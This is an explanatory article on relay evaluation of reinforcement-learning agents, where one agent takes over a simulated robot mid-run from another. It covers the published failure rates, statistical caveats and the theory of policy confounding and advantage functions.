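Some agents need recent observations as well as the current one. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agents received the current screen image and the three before it, because a single image shows where an enemy is but not which way it is moving. When such an agent takes over from another, the program also has to pass on the three previous images from the other agent's run. If it uses copies of the current image instead, every enemy will appear to be standing still.

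An agent with a recurrent network carries an internal memory from one step to the next. If the test agent's memory is empty at the takeover, the agent may fail because it lacks the earlier history rather than because the position is unfamiliar. A reasonable solution is to run its network on everything the stranger agent observed and ignore the actions the network chooses until the takeover. Copying the stranger agent's memory would not help, because the same numbers generally mean something different in another network. Lan and colleagues' SAC and TD3 agents did not have this problem because their simple networks had no memory.

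Clocks can also be wrong after a state is restored. Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state*, the documentation for another simulator, says that restoring a snapshot resets the simulated time to zero. A controller that times its steps by that clock would be out of phase with the robot's legs. The program that enforces the 1,000-step limit may keep a separate count, and it could end the test early if that count carries over from an earlier episode. The researcher should not record such an early ending as a fall.

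Observation scaling is easy to overlook. Many training programs subtract a running average from each observation and divide by its standard deviation, and each agent has its own values for both. Suppose a stranger agent reaches a state where the torso is at a height of 1.20. If its average is 1.25 and its standard deviation is 0.05, it scales the height to −1. A test agent with an average of 1.15 and the same standard deviation should receive +1. If the program passes on the −1, the test agent will respond as though the torso were at 1.10, and may push upwards when it should not. The program should transfer the raw state and let the test agent apply its own scaling, with the averages frozen so that the test does not change them.

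Two controls would catch most of these errors. Restarting the stranger agent from its own saved states shows whether the physical state is complete. Restarting the test agent from its own mid-run states shows whether its memory, images and clocks are preserved. Lan and colleagues report something close to the second control for one Humanoid agent, which failed rarely from its own states but often from those of five other agents. A general fault in saving and restoring is therefore unlikely to explain its failures. Neither control would detect the use of another agent's scaling values, because each agent would receive its own. To find this error, the researcher has to compare the numbers entering the test agent's network with those its usual program produces from the same raw state.

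Some environments have no snapshot to load. *The Replay Gap* (2026), which studies switching between language models partway through a software task, rebuilds the situation by repeating the earlier commands. In its check, 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands gave the same return code as before. A matching return code is good evidence that the situation is the same, though a command can succeed both times but leave different files.

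### How independent a stranger agent must be

A controllable and correctly transferred state is still a poor test if the test agent would have reached it anyway. Lan and colleagues require stranger agents to be trained independently. They contrast this with hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together to take turns at one task. Those agents have already encountered the states their partners leave them in during training.

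In most of the experiments, independent agents are ones trained in separate runs, with the same method or different ones. A new seed was enough on Humanoid, where each agent settled into its own posture. It might not be enough on a task with only one good solution, since every run could learn much the same behaviour.

Agents from separate runs may also follow similar paths, despite different seeds, if both learned from the same recorded human demonstrations or if one trained from the other's saved states, as in Zhao and colleagues' method. Such an agent can still take part in a relay, but its success would show only that it copes with positions it has practised.

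A takeover can be easier when the two agents' training differs more. Lan and colleagues trained 40 SAC agents on Humanoid with randomly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as learning rates, batch size and network structure. When they used the best ten as stranger agents, the failure rate of ordinary SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 16.6%. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of the new agents were worse and moved more slowly, which made their robots easier to take over.

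A varied set of stranger agents can therefore produce an easier test, and two failure rates are comparable only if they come from the same set. It would help to report how fast the stranger agents move and how far their states are from the test agent's own. That distance could be measured from each takeover state to the nearest state in the test agent's ordinary runs. If failures rise with distance while a third agent still succeeds from the same states, the test agent is more likely failing because the states are unfamiliar than because they are difficult.

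## Relay evaluation in simulated robots: procedure and results

Lan and colleagues presented their relay results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. On three of their four simulated robots, agents that almost never fell when continuing from states they had reached themselves often fell after taking over from another agent. On the fourth robot, agents usually stayed upright after taking over.

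### The procedure

All four robots run on MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has a full body that is harder to balance than the others. Lan and colleagues used four training methods on each robot. Three were SAC, TD3 and PPO. The last was SA-PPO on Humanoid and a related error-resistant version of PPO, ATLA-PPO, on the other robots. The test went as follows:

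1. Train ten agents with each method on each robot, in separate runs. This gives 40 agents per robot and 160 in all. SAC and TD3 agents practised for three million steps and PPO agents for one million.
2. Pick one agent as the stranger agent. Run it 200 times from the normal start and keep the 100 runs with the highest returns.
3. Sample five states from each of these runs, between steps 1 and 500. The stranger agent now has 500 takeover states.
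4. Reset the simulator to one of these states and give control to a different agent, which takes the action its policy rates best at every step.
5. Count a success if the robot lasts another 500 steps, and a failure if the simulator ends the run before then.
6. Repeat this for the other states and the other agents, so that every agent serves both as a test agent and as a stranger agent.
7. Average the failure rates for each combination of test method and stranger method, and compare them with the reference failure rate.

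Each test agent faces 39 stranger agents. If every test agent takes over from all the strangers' states, each makes 19,500 takeovers, and the 40 agents for one robot make 780,000 in total.

The simulator's rules define failure, and they differ between robots. Humanoid fails only if its height leaves a set range. Hopper also fails if it tilts too far or if certain other state values become too large. The running robot HalfCheetah has no such rule, and its simulation continues even after it falls over, so Lan and colleagues left it out. Their definition also allows a very low return to count as failure, so they could have included HalfCheetah, but they would have had to choose the threshold themselves.

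### How the scores are averaged

Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, and each supplies 500 takeover states. Each cell in this invented example gives the share of the stranger agent's states from which the test agent fails.

| States from | A takes over | B takes over | C takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 70% |
| B | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 0% |

The diagonal shows each agent's failure rate from its own states, and the average, 1%, is the reference failure rate. In the other six cells, agents take over from states reached by strangers, and the average failure rate is (20 + 70 + 10 + 80 + 30 + 40) / 6 = 41.7%.

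Each column shows how well one agent takes over from the others. C fails from 75% of the other agents' states on average, and A from only 20%. Each row shows how hard one agent's states are for the others. C's states are slightly easier, with an average failure rate of 35%, compared with 45% for both A's and B's. The overall average of 41.7% doesn't show that C is both a poor test agent and an easy stranger agent.

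If A and B were SAC agents and C were a TD3 agent, the results for each combination of methods would be:

- SAC agents on SAC states: (20 + 10) / 2 = 15%
- SAC agents on TD3 states: (30 + 40) / 2 = 35%
- TD3 agents on SAC states: (70 + 80) / 2 = 75%

With ten agents per method, each same-method average covers 90 pairs, because no agent is paired with itself. Each average across two methods covers 100 pairs.

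### Failure rates on the four robots

Lan and colleagues found the highest failure rates on Humanoid.

| Stranger agents | Reference | SAC takes over | TD3 takes over | PPO takes over | SA-PPO takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.92% | 38.0% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 65.1% |
| TD3 | 0.62% | 33.6% | 60.5% | 78.4% | 67.5% |
| PPO | 3.91% | 48.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 63.2% |
| SA-PPO | 0.12% | 83.8% | 96.2% | 92.9% | 77.0% |

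PPO agents failed from 81.6% of the states supplied by other PPO agents, compared with a reference failure rate of 3.9%. SAC agents did better, but their failure rate still rose from 0.92% to 38.0% when they took over from other SAC agents. TD3 agents did worst, failing from 96.2% of the states supplied by SA-PPO agents.

The reference rates differ somewhat from the failure rates in ordinary evaluation. For SAC agents on Humanoid, the ordinary failure rate was 0.62% over full runs. The difference was larger on Hopper, where SAC agents fell in 5.75% of ordinary runs but had a reference rate of 0.37%. Keeping the better half of each agent's runs probably explains much of the difference, since it tends to remove runs that ended in a fall.

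The next table gives the same-method results for the other three robots, with the reference rate in brackets.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 26.9% (0.78%) | 32.6% (0.37%) | 2.7% (0.63%) |
| TD3 | 36.9% (0.31%) | 19.8% (0.53%) | 10.0% (1.11%) |
| PPO | 70.1% (0.00%) | 56.5% (0.85%) | 3.5% (1.03%) |
| ATLA-PPO | 76.2% (0.64%) | 39.5% (0.01%) | 3.8% (1.26%) |

SAC agents had the lowest failure rate in 14 of the 16 combinations of robot and stranger method. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term in SAC's objective, which encourages exploration. However, PPO agents had only a third as much practice as SAC agents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

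Taking over from an agent trained with the same method wasn't reliably easier. SAC agents on Walker2d failed from 26.9% of SAC states but only 14.5% of PPO states. How well the stranger agent was doing seems to matter more. On Humanoid, the more the strangers earned over the 500 steps after the takeover state, the more often SAC test agents failed from their states. TD3 strangers earned the least (about 2,700), followed by SAC and then PPO strangers. SA-PPO strangers earned the most, about 3,300 to 3,400, and SAC agents failed from 83.8% of their states. The same pattern holds without exception on Walker2d and nearly holds on Hopper. Since the strangers generally stayed upright, the differences in return are probably mostly differences in speed. The link between return and failure is only a correlation across four groups of agents per robot, but it fits the suggestion that a fast robot is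 harder to take over.

A high ordinary return did not always come with a good relay score. On Humanoid, SA-PPO agents had the highest ordinary return, about 6,600 compared with 5,600 for SAC agents, but they failed more often than SAC agents from every group of states except those reached by SA-PPO agents.

### The Ant exception

Ant's failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 10.0% across all 16 combinations. Lan and colleagues attribute these low rates to Ant's four legs, which make a fall much less likely. The rates were still about 2 to 14 times the reference rates, so states reached by other agents caused some extra failures.

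*SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a SAC policy to keep an Ant robot near its normal pose, starting from heavily randomised positions. The policy could not stabilise the robot reliably, although the same approach worked well on HalfCheetah. Good runs by stranger agents probably contain few positions this difficult, so the relay gives little information about them and does not show that Ant agents can recover from almost any position.

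A success on Ant may also mean less than a success on Humanoid. Lan and colleagues count any run that the simulator does not end as a success, so a robot that stood still for 500 steps would pass. They report that SAC agents that stayed up on the other three robots also earned normal returns, but they report no returns after takeovers on Ant.

### Why thousands of takeovers are not thousands of observations

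The invented agents A, B and C took over 3,000 times from states reached by other agents. If these takeovers were independent, the margin of error around the 41.7% average would be about two percentage points. But without C, the average would have been 15%. The main uncertainty is which agents training happened to produce, and testing the same agents from more states does not reduce it.

In statistics, this arrangement is called a round-robin design. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), a statistical paper on data about pairs, describes it as one in which every member of a group is paired with every other. A group of n members has n(n − 1) directed pairs, since A taking over from B is a different test from B taking over from A. A simple model of the failure rate when agent j takes over from agent i is

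yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how much harder than average agent i's states are, bⱼ is how much worse than average agent j is at taking over, and cᵢⱼ is anything particular to that pair. If each pair has K independently chosen states, the variance of the overall average is roughly

(σ_a² + σ_b² + 2σ_ab) / n + σ_c² / (n(n − 1)) + σ_e² / (n(n − 1)K)

Here σ_a², σ_b² and σ_c² are the variances of the three terms, σ_ab is the covariance between an agent's a and its b, and σ_e² is the variance of single takeovers within a pair. Raising K, the number of states, shrinks only the last part. Shrinking the first part, which is likely to dominate with ten agents, requires more agents.

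The model is a simplification, because cᵢⱼ and cⱼᵢ may be related. If two Humanoid agents hold similar postures, each should take over from the other more easily. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) examines a more general approach, the dyadic-robust variance estimator, which assumes independence only between pairs that have no member in common. Another option is to draw ten agents at random with replacement, average the results of the pairs they form, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the average varies.

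The choice makes a great difference to the result for SAC agents on Humanoid. Lan and colleagues give it as 38.0 ± 33.9%. If 33.9 is the standard deviation between pairs, approximate 95% intervals are:

| What counts as an independent observation | Number | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each takeover | 45,000 | 37.6% to 38.4% |
| Each pair of agents | 90 | 31% to 45% |
| Each agent | 10 | 14% to 62% |

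The widest interval applies if the spread comes mainly from differences between agents, and the middle one if it comes mainly from particular pairings. Even the bottom of the widest interval is about 15 times the reference rate of 0.92%, so it is safe to say that SAC agents fail much more often from strangers' states than from their own. The exact figure of 38.0% and small differences between methods are far less certain.

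### What the large spreads mean

Lan and colleagues do not define their ± figures, and they seem to have calculated them in more than one way. A set of single pass-or-fail results with failure rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). For their result of 16.6 ± 37.2%, this formula gives 37.2, so the ± there is the spread across single takeovers. For their result of 38.0 ± 33.9%, it gives 48.5, so the 33.9 is probably the spread across agents or pairs. They also report a failure rate of 13.2% for one group of agents twice, once with ± 33.8 and once with ± 6.84.

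If the 33.9 does describe pairs or agents, their results must have varied widely, since failure rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have a standard deviation of only 28.9. SAC's results on Hopper are even more spread out, at 32.6 ± 36.0%. With spreads this wide, many results must lie near the extremes, where some takeovers almost always succeed and others almost always fail, so the 38% average would describe few of the actual pairings.

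The spread for Hopper stays between 33 and 37 whichever method trained the other agents, possibly because a few weak SAC agents failed no matter whose states they started from, while the rest did well. The full agent-by-agent table would show whether this happened, and would be more informative than any single ± figure.

No single number of agents is enough for every relay evaluation. Henderson and colleagues made the same point about training runs and suggested power analysis, which estimates how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size. For a relay, the sample size in that analysis should be the number of agents. Adding ten agents would usually be more useful than collecting another 500 states from each existing agent, though it takes much more computation.

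### Shorter tests and other definitions of failure

A test agent might take over successfully and then fall much later for an unrelated reason. To see when failures happened, Lan and colleagues repeated the Humanoid test with SAC agents and shorter horizons.

| Stranger agents | Failed within 50 steps | Within 100 | Within 200 | Within 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 30.7% | 32.3% | 38.0% |
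| TD3 | 11.2% | 21.7% | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| PPO | 28.8% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 48.8% |
| SA-PPO | 73.8% | 82.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% |

More than half of the failures on SAC states happened within 50 steps and about four fifths within 100, so most Humanoid failures come from the takeover itself. A 100-step test would have found most of them in a fifth of the simulation time.

The simulator's rule might also be too strict, ending runs that the agent could have saved. To check this, Lan and colleagues let the robots continue after the simulator would normally have stopped the run. They counted a run as a failure if its return over 500 steps was below a threshold. A normal SAC agent earns about 2,800 over the same number of steps. On SAC states, the failure rate was 30.6% with a threshold of 500, 32.3% with 1,000 and 32.5% with 1,500. They conclude that the rule is not too strict, since most robots that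 broke it had no chance of a high score.

These results overlap with those for the shorter horizons more than they appear to. A normal SAC agent earns about 5.7 points per step, so it passes 500 points after roughly 90 steps and 1,000 after roughly 180. If a fallen robot earns almost nothing, a return below 500 means much the same as a fall within the first 90 steps. The measured rates fit this, since 30.6% of runs earned less than 500 and 30.7% failed within 100 steps, while 32.3% earned less than 1,000 and 32.3% failed within 200. The results for the other three groups of strangers match almost as closely. Both checks show that agents that fall early rarely recover.

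Raising the threshold from 1,000 points to 1,500, which corresponds to a fall within about 265 steps, adds only 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. Yet the rate over the full 500 steps is 38.0%, more than five points higher. Perhaps many agents fall in the second half of the test. The 38.0% may instead come from a different batch of runs than the two checks, which would explain why its ± is 33.9 while theirs are between 7 and 11. In that case, almost all the failures happen within 200 steps, and the 500-step rate for the newer batch used in the checks would probably be nearer 33%. Either figure is far above the reference rate.

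The shorter horizons covered only Humanoid, and Hopper may behave differently. SAC agents that failed on Humanoid after taking over from SAC strangers earned about 319 points, roughly a tenth of what the strangers earned over the same 500 steps. Those that failed on Hopper earned about 1,032 points, more than half of the strangers' 1,872, so many must have kept going for hundreds of steps before they fell. A 100-step test would miss these failures. Some of them may have little to do with the takeover, since SAC hoppers also fell in 5.75% of ordinary runs.

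### Different strangers and different parts of the run

The choice of strangers affected the results more than the horizon did. On Humanoid, the failure rate of SAC agents dropped from 38.0% to 16.6% when the strangers were SAC agents trained with random hyperparameters. The rate for TD3 agents also fell, from 83.9% to 55.8%. But the rate for PPO agents fell only from 83.9% to 79.5%, and the rate for SA-PPO agents stayed at 65%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the new strangers were easier because they moved more slowly. If so, the slower pace mainly helped the SAC and TD3 agents.

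How the procedure samples states also affects the score. The test agent always takes over in the first half of the stranger agent's run, and can do so after a single step. The robot is then still almost in its normal starting position, which every test agent has encountered often in training.

Suppose the first 50 steps are this familiar and no test agent fails from them. If the procedure samples evenly from steps 1 to 500, these states make up a tenth of the total, so an overall failure rate of 38.0% would mean a rate of 38.0 / 0.9 = 42.2% from the remaining states. The true effect could be smaller, because a robot that is still speeding up may be hard to control even a few steps after the start. Lan and colleagues do not break down their results by takeover time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

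Leaving out the second half of the run matters only if it contains different states. Once a robot has settled into a steady gait, its state at step 800 is probably much like its state at step 400. But if it keeps gaining speed or slowly drifts into another posture, the later states could be harder. A 200-step test would allow takeovers up to step 800 and could show whether they are harder.

The procedure also keeps only the better half of each stranger's runs, which selects the faster ones. Faster strangers seem to be harder to take over from, so this probably has the opposite effect and raises the failure rates. The published rates could therefore be too low or too high for a typical moment in a typical run. Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by reporting failure rates separately for early, middle and late takeovers, and for fast and slow runs.

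### How the agents fail

The separate clusters on the map of Humanoid states, described earlier, suggest that a stranger's states are unfamiliar to the test agent. The agents' different postures suggest a physical reason for the failures. As Lan and colleagues point out, an agent that takes over has to move the body from the stranger's posture into its own without losing balance. Agents that pass the test do this and then run in their usual style.

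On Humanoid, SAC agents that survived a takeover from another SAC agent earned an average return of 2,733 over the next 500 steps, almost the same as the 2,743 earned from those states by the agents they replaced. Those that failed earned only 319. So an agent either recovers its normal running or falls quickly, with little in between.

Methods other than the three main ones also produce different gaits on this robot. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) trained much simpler policies with 100 random seeds and found a variety of Humanoid gaits. The method got stuck in some of these gaits and could not reach a better one.

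Lan and colleagues also asked whether an agent's own Q-values could be used to predict failure. For each takeover state, they recorded the Q-value of the SAC agent's preferred action. The table gives the averages for states reached by SAC strangers.

| Robot | Agent's own states | Strangers' states, passed | Strangers' states, failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 ± 21 | 305 ± 182 | 103 ± 136 |
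| Walker2d | 522 ± 73 | 394 ± 112 | 298 ± 135 |
| Hopper | 363 ± 20 | 355 ± 29 | 337 ± 47 |

On all three robots, the estimates were lower for states the agent failed from. This differs from the Amidar results, where the agent overestimated its score in every unfamiliar condition, though the two studies used different methods and measures.

The Q-values would still be an unreliable warning of failure. If the ± figures are standard deviations over states and the values follow a bell curve, a random failed state would have a lower Q-value than a random passed state about 81% of the time on Humanoid, 71% on Walker2d and 63% on Hopper, the last not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single threshold also wouldn't work for all strangers. On Humanoid, the states the agent passed from SA-PPO strangers had a lower average Q-value (140) than the states it failed from TD3 strangers (145).

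The estimates also fell in states the agent could handle. On Humanoid, the agent's Q-value for passed states was about half its value for its own states, yet it then earned a normal return. A low Q-value therefore seems partly to reflect that a state is unfamiliar, whether or not the agent can handle it. Lan and colleagues later used this signal to choose practice states in Self-Trajectory Augmentation, their training remedy.

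Training against perturbed observations did not prepare agents for takeovers. On Humanoid, SA-PPO agents still failed 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 78% to 93% for ordinary PPO agents. ATLA-PPO agents also did better than PPO agents on Hopper, but on Walker2d they did slightly worse when taking over from all four groups of strangers. These methods teach an agent to cope when its readings are slightly wrong. After a takeover the readings are correct, but the robot is in a position very different from those the agent is used to.

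### Later research

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of relay evaluation or used it in published work on newer training methods. The failure rates above come from one research group's agents in 2023, trained with algorithms that mostly date from 2017 and 2018. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) cites these rates as evidence that agents pick up misleading correlations from their own regular behaviour, but tests that idea in three small environments without repeating the relay.

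Newer methods still produce agents that behave differently from one seed to the next. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with some seeds, a robot arm learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) measures such differences by pooling the states that separately trained agents visit and comparing the actions the agents would choose in each one. Its training method reduced the differences by up to a factor of 100 across 18 control tasks. Agents trained this way might do well in a relay against each other simply because their paths are so similar, which would be weak evidence of how they would handle states reached by an agent that behaves differently.

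*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran a pretrained policy 100 times in a simulated building to find which rooms it could reach, then started a fine-tuned policy from ten random positions in each of those rooms. This test comes close to a relay, but the starting positions did not come from the pretrained policy's runs, so it was not a takeover in the same sense.

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most similar later test, is a benchmark for robot arms that follow written instructions. It rebuilt situations from the middle of other policies' runs by replaying the same actions, then had six policies try to finish the task. All six had succeeded at least 85% of the time from the normal start on LIBERO, one of the two simulators, but the best completed only 64.4% of the rebuilt situations. One policy dropped from 98.8% to 48.0%.

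Many of the situations come from runs that failed, whereas relay evaluation takes its states from runs that went well. This reverses the usual pattern in the agent-by-agent table. On RoboTwin, the other simulator, policies completed only 15% to 20% of the situations they had produced, while the best alternative policy completed 58% to 70%. Li and colleagues also kept only situations from which four screening policies succeeded in 10% to 90% of trials. This removes both nearly impossible situations and those that almost every policy can handle, so the success rates cannot be compared directly with relay results.

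Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, collected 2,178 situations from the failures of six models and found an even larger drop in success. On one group of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6% of the time from the normal start and 15.6% of the time after a failure. Here too, something had already gone wrong, such as a missed grasp or a bowl knocked out of place. A relay between these models would instead start from runs in which the first model was succeeding, so it would show whether the models also have trouble with each other's normal behaviour.

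## Why agents fail on paths they do not normally take

An agent may fail after taking over from another agent because it never trained in that position. It may also have learned a misleading shortcut from its own routine. If an agent always does things in the same order, one fact about its situation can reliably indicate another, and the agent can learn to act on the first fact alone. That shortcut can fail on another agent's path, where the first fact may not indicate the second.

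*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) named this kind of misleading correlation policy confounding. It harms out-of-trajectory generalisation, the paper's term for performing well on unfamiliar paths through an unchanged environment. In the paper's example, an office robot fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only to make copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to reach the coffee machine, but comes back with a copy instead of coffee. The robot already knew the room and the task, and only the route was new. A wet floor would be a different kind of problem because it would change how the robot moves.

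### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict failures after a takeover, and both predict that more varied training will help. Neither result can therefore decide between them.

If an agent fails because it lacks experience, failures should become more common as states get further from the training data, and the agent should never have handled those states well. If it fails because it learned a shortcut, it may have handled them well early in training, while its behaviour still varied, and lost the ability later. It should also fail in states that look ordinary except for one fact it has learned to ignore, and changing that fact should not change its action.

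The agent's value estimates are another clue to why it fails. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one should expect its usual return, while the estimate of an agent that simply lacks experience could be too high, too low or about right.

The two causes can also occur together. An agent keeps using a shortcut only if it rarely reaches states where the shortcut fails, so every shortcut depends on a gap in the agent's experience, though many gaps involve no shortcut.

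### The Key2Door example

Key2Door is a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right. In the version that Suau used in 2025, locations are numbered 0 to 6 and the agent starts at location 2. It can move left or right, and it observes its location and whether it has the key. It earns 1 point for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 points at each step.

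The best plan is to go left for the key, then turn round and walk to the door. An agent that follows this plan passes through location 2 both without the key and with it, but from location 3 onwards it always has the key. From there, a policy that checks for the key and one that uses only the location choose the same actions and earn the same return, so the reward does not favour checking.

If a researcher starts the agent at location 6 without the key, it should walk back to fetch the key. But an agent that relies on location alone moves right and arrives at a door it can't open. Location 6 is connected with having the key only because the agent always fetches the key first. In some earlier research on misleading cues, by contrast, the researchers built the cue into the training environment.

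### The formal definition

Suau and colleagues describe a state as a set of variables, such as location and key. A state representation, written Φ, keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if two conditions hold for all states s and s′ and every action a:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

Σ T(s″ | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

The sum covers every next state s″ whose kept variables have the same values as in s′. Together, the conditions mean that the kept variables are enough to predict the reward and their own next values. In Key2Door, location and key together are Markov, but location alone is not, because moving right from location 6 can earn a point or nothing.

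A representation is π-Markov, meaning Markov for one policy π, if the same conditions hold in the states π visits and for the actions π might take there. From location 3 onwards, location alone is π-Markov for the best policy. Suau and colleagues proved that a π-Markov representation never needs more variables than the smallest fully Markov one and sometimes needs fewer.

A policy π confounds a representation if, for some states and some action, at least one of these is true:

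R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

Pr^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ Pr^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The do-operator, which comes from research on cause and effect, distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. The left side of the first line is the reward in the agent's own runs, where the agent always has the key at location 6, so moving right earns the point. On the right side, someone places the agent at location 6. Every state with that location counts, including those π never visits, so moving right may earn the point or nothing. Because the two sides differ, the policy confounds the representation. A takeover is a similar intervention, but it covers only states that some stranger agent reaches.

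Suau and colleagues also proved that π must confound any π-Markov representation that drops a variable the smallest Markov representation needs. If π did not confound it, the representation's predictions would hold in every state with the same values of the kept variables, including states π never visits. The representation would then be Markov with fewer variables than the smallest Markov representation, which is a contradiction.

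A confounded representation can also depend on a variable that is irrelevant to the task. If an agent always starts in the same place and takes the same route, its position depends only on the time, so the agent can choose every move by the time alone. Suau and colleagues see the memorised action sequences that work in deterministic Atari games as an example of this.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

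Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in three small environments. They tested the agents at intervals during training, both in the original environments and in altered versions that forced the agents off their usual paths.

| Environment | Task | What the agent can learn to ignore | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Go to the green or purple goal, as a signal at the start indicates | The signal, once it is on its usual path to that goal | Ice makes the agent slip onto the other path |
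| Key2Door | Fetch the key, then open the door | Whether it has the key | The agent starts near the door without the key |
| Diversion | Cross a grid with two rows | Which row it is in | A diversion sign forces it into the bottom row |

In this version of Key2Door, the agent can't see whether it has the key and must infer this from where it has been. Frozen T-Maze also requires memory. But agents also fail in Diversion, which doesn't require memory because the observation always includes the row, so forgetting the past can't fully explain the failures.

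The results, averaged over ten seeds, followed the same pattern in all three environments. PPO's return in the altered version rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN played optimally in both versions, even long after its policy had settled. PPO's decline is hard to explain by lack of experience alone, because its agents had done better on the unfamiliar paths earlier in training.

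Suau and colleagues also checked whether PPO had stopped using the signal in Frozen T-Maze. They gave the policy the same ten past observations twice, switching the signal from green to purple the second time, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong effect at the top right of the maze. By 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start. The agent had learned to use the signal late in the maze and then stopped, which is direct evidence of a shortcut.

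PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so the comparison between them doesn't show that stored experience protected DQN. A better test changed only the size of DQN's replay buffer. DQN did well in the altered environments with 100,000 stored experiences, but its performance there declined with 10,000. DQN began by choosing every action at random and gradually reduced the share of random actions to zero over its first 20,000 steps. The small buffer had lost all of this varied experience by step 30,000, while the large one still held all of it at step 100,000.

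Random actions helped in two of the three environments. In Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer generalised well if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO also performed well on the altered maze when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Results were similar in Diversion, but random actions did not solve the problem in Key2Door.

Suau's later calculations suggest why Key2Door is harder. If 20% of a perfect agent's actions are replaced with random ones, it still makes the right move 90% of the time, because there are only two possible moves. Such an agent lacks the key on fewer than one in a thousand of its visits to location 6, so it hardly ever experiences the case that would correct the habit.

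Relay evaluation can find these habits only where good agents behave differently from one another. It would miss the one in Key2Door, because every well-trained agent fetches the key first and no stranger agent's high-return run includes location 6 without the key. Frozen T-Maze has several equally short routes to each goal, so a stranger agent could carry the green signal along a path that the test agent uses only for purple. A test agent that relied on location would then go to the wrong goal, which would expose the habit.

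### How the advantage function affects these habits

PPO is a policy-gradient method. These methods make an action more or less likely according to a score. The score could be the action's Q-value, but most of these methods use its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average return the policy gets from state s. A positive advantage means the action did better than the policy's average. Subtracting V leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy.

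Suau argued in 2025 that advantages also weaken policy confounding. Suppose the network that estimates V uses only the variables in Φ(s). Its estimate is then an average over all the states that share those variables, weighted by how often the agent visits each one. Suau proved that

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P(s, a | Φ(s)) is the share of visits with those variables in which the exact state is s and the action is a. Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other state-action pairs with the same variables, weighted by how common they are. The first factor shrinks the advantage of common pairs but barely changes that of rare pairs.

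The next table applies this to an agent at location 6 that looks only at its location. Under any policy, moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Share of visits without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
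| 90% | under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If training uses Q-values, the update for each step right with the key has a weight of 1, even after the agent has mastered that step. These updates keep strengthening "move right at location 6", and because the agent uses the same network with and without the key, they can erase what the agent learned to do without it. If training uses advantages, the weight falls to 0.006 as the policy improves. A step right without the key gets a large negative weight, but by then such steps are so rare that most batches contain none. Late in training, the benefit of using advantages therefore probably comes mostly from the weaker updates in common states.

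Suau tested this with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, using ten seeds in the same three environments. Agents trained on Q-values did well in the original environments and poorly in the altered ones, while agents trained on advantages did well in both. In Frozen T-Maze, the Q-value agents settled on one path for each signal, while the advantage agents kept using several. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

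This seems to contradict the earlier experiments, in which PPO failed even though it already used advantages. Suau attributes the failure to normalisation, which most versions of PPO apply to the advantages. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) explains that the program usually does this within each small batch, by subtracting the average advantage and dividing by the standard deviation. The post cites evidence that normalisation has little effect on ordinary performance, but in Suau's altered Key2Door, PPO performed poorly with it and well without it.

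Normalisation divides every advantage in a batch by the same number, so a rare step still has more weight than a common one. The main drawback is that updates no longer shrink as the policy improves. Suppose a batch contains only steps from location 6 with the key, and the agent correctly moved right in 90% of them. After normalisation, the advantage of moving right is 0.33 and that of moving left is −3, however small the original values were.

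The theorem assumes that Q-values come at least partly from actual returns, which depend on the full state. If the Q-values came entirely from a network's estimates, that network could ignore the same variables as the policy, and the equation would no longer hold in this form. Suau also does not claim that advantages guarantee a representation free of shortcuts.

### Do the robot results fit?

PPO's results in the relay fit the theory well. PPO trains only on data from its current policy. On Humanoid and Walker2d, PPO agents failed far more often than SAC agents when they took over from PPO strangers. But the PPO agents also had less training, which would explain the same result.

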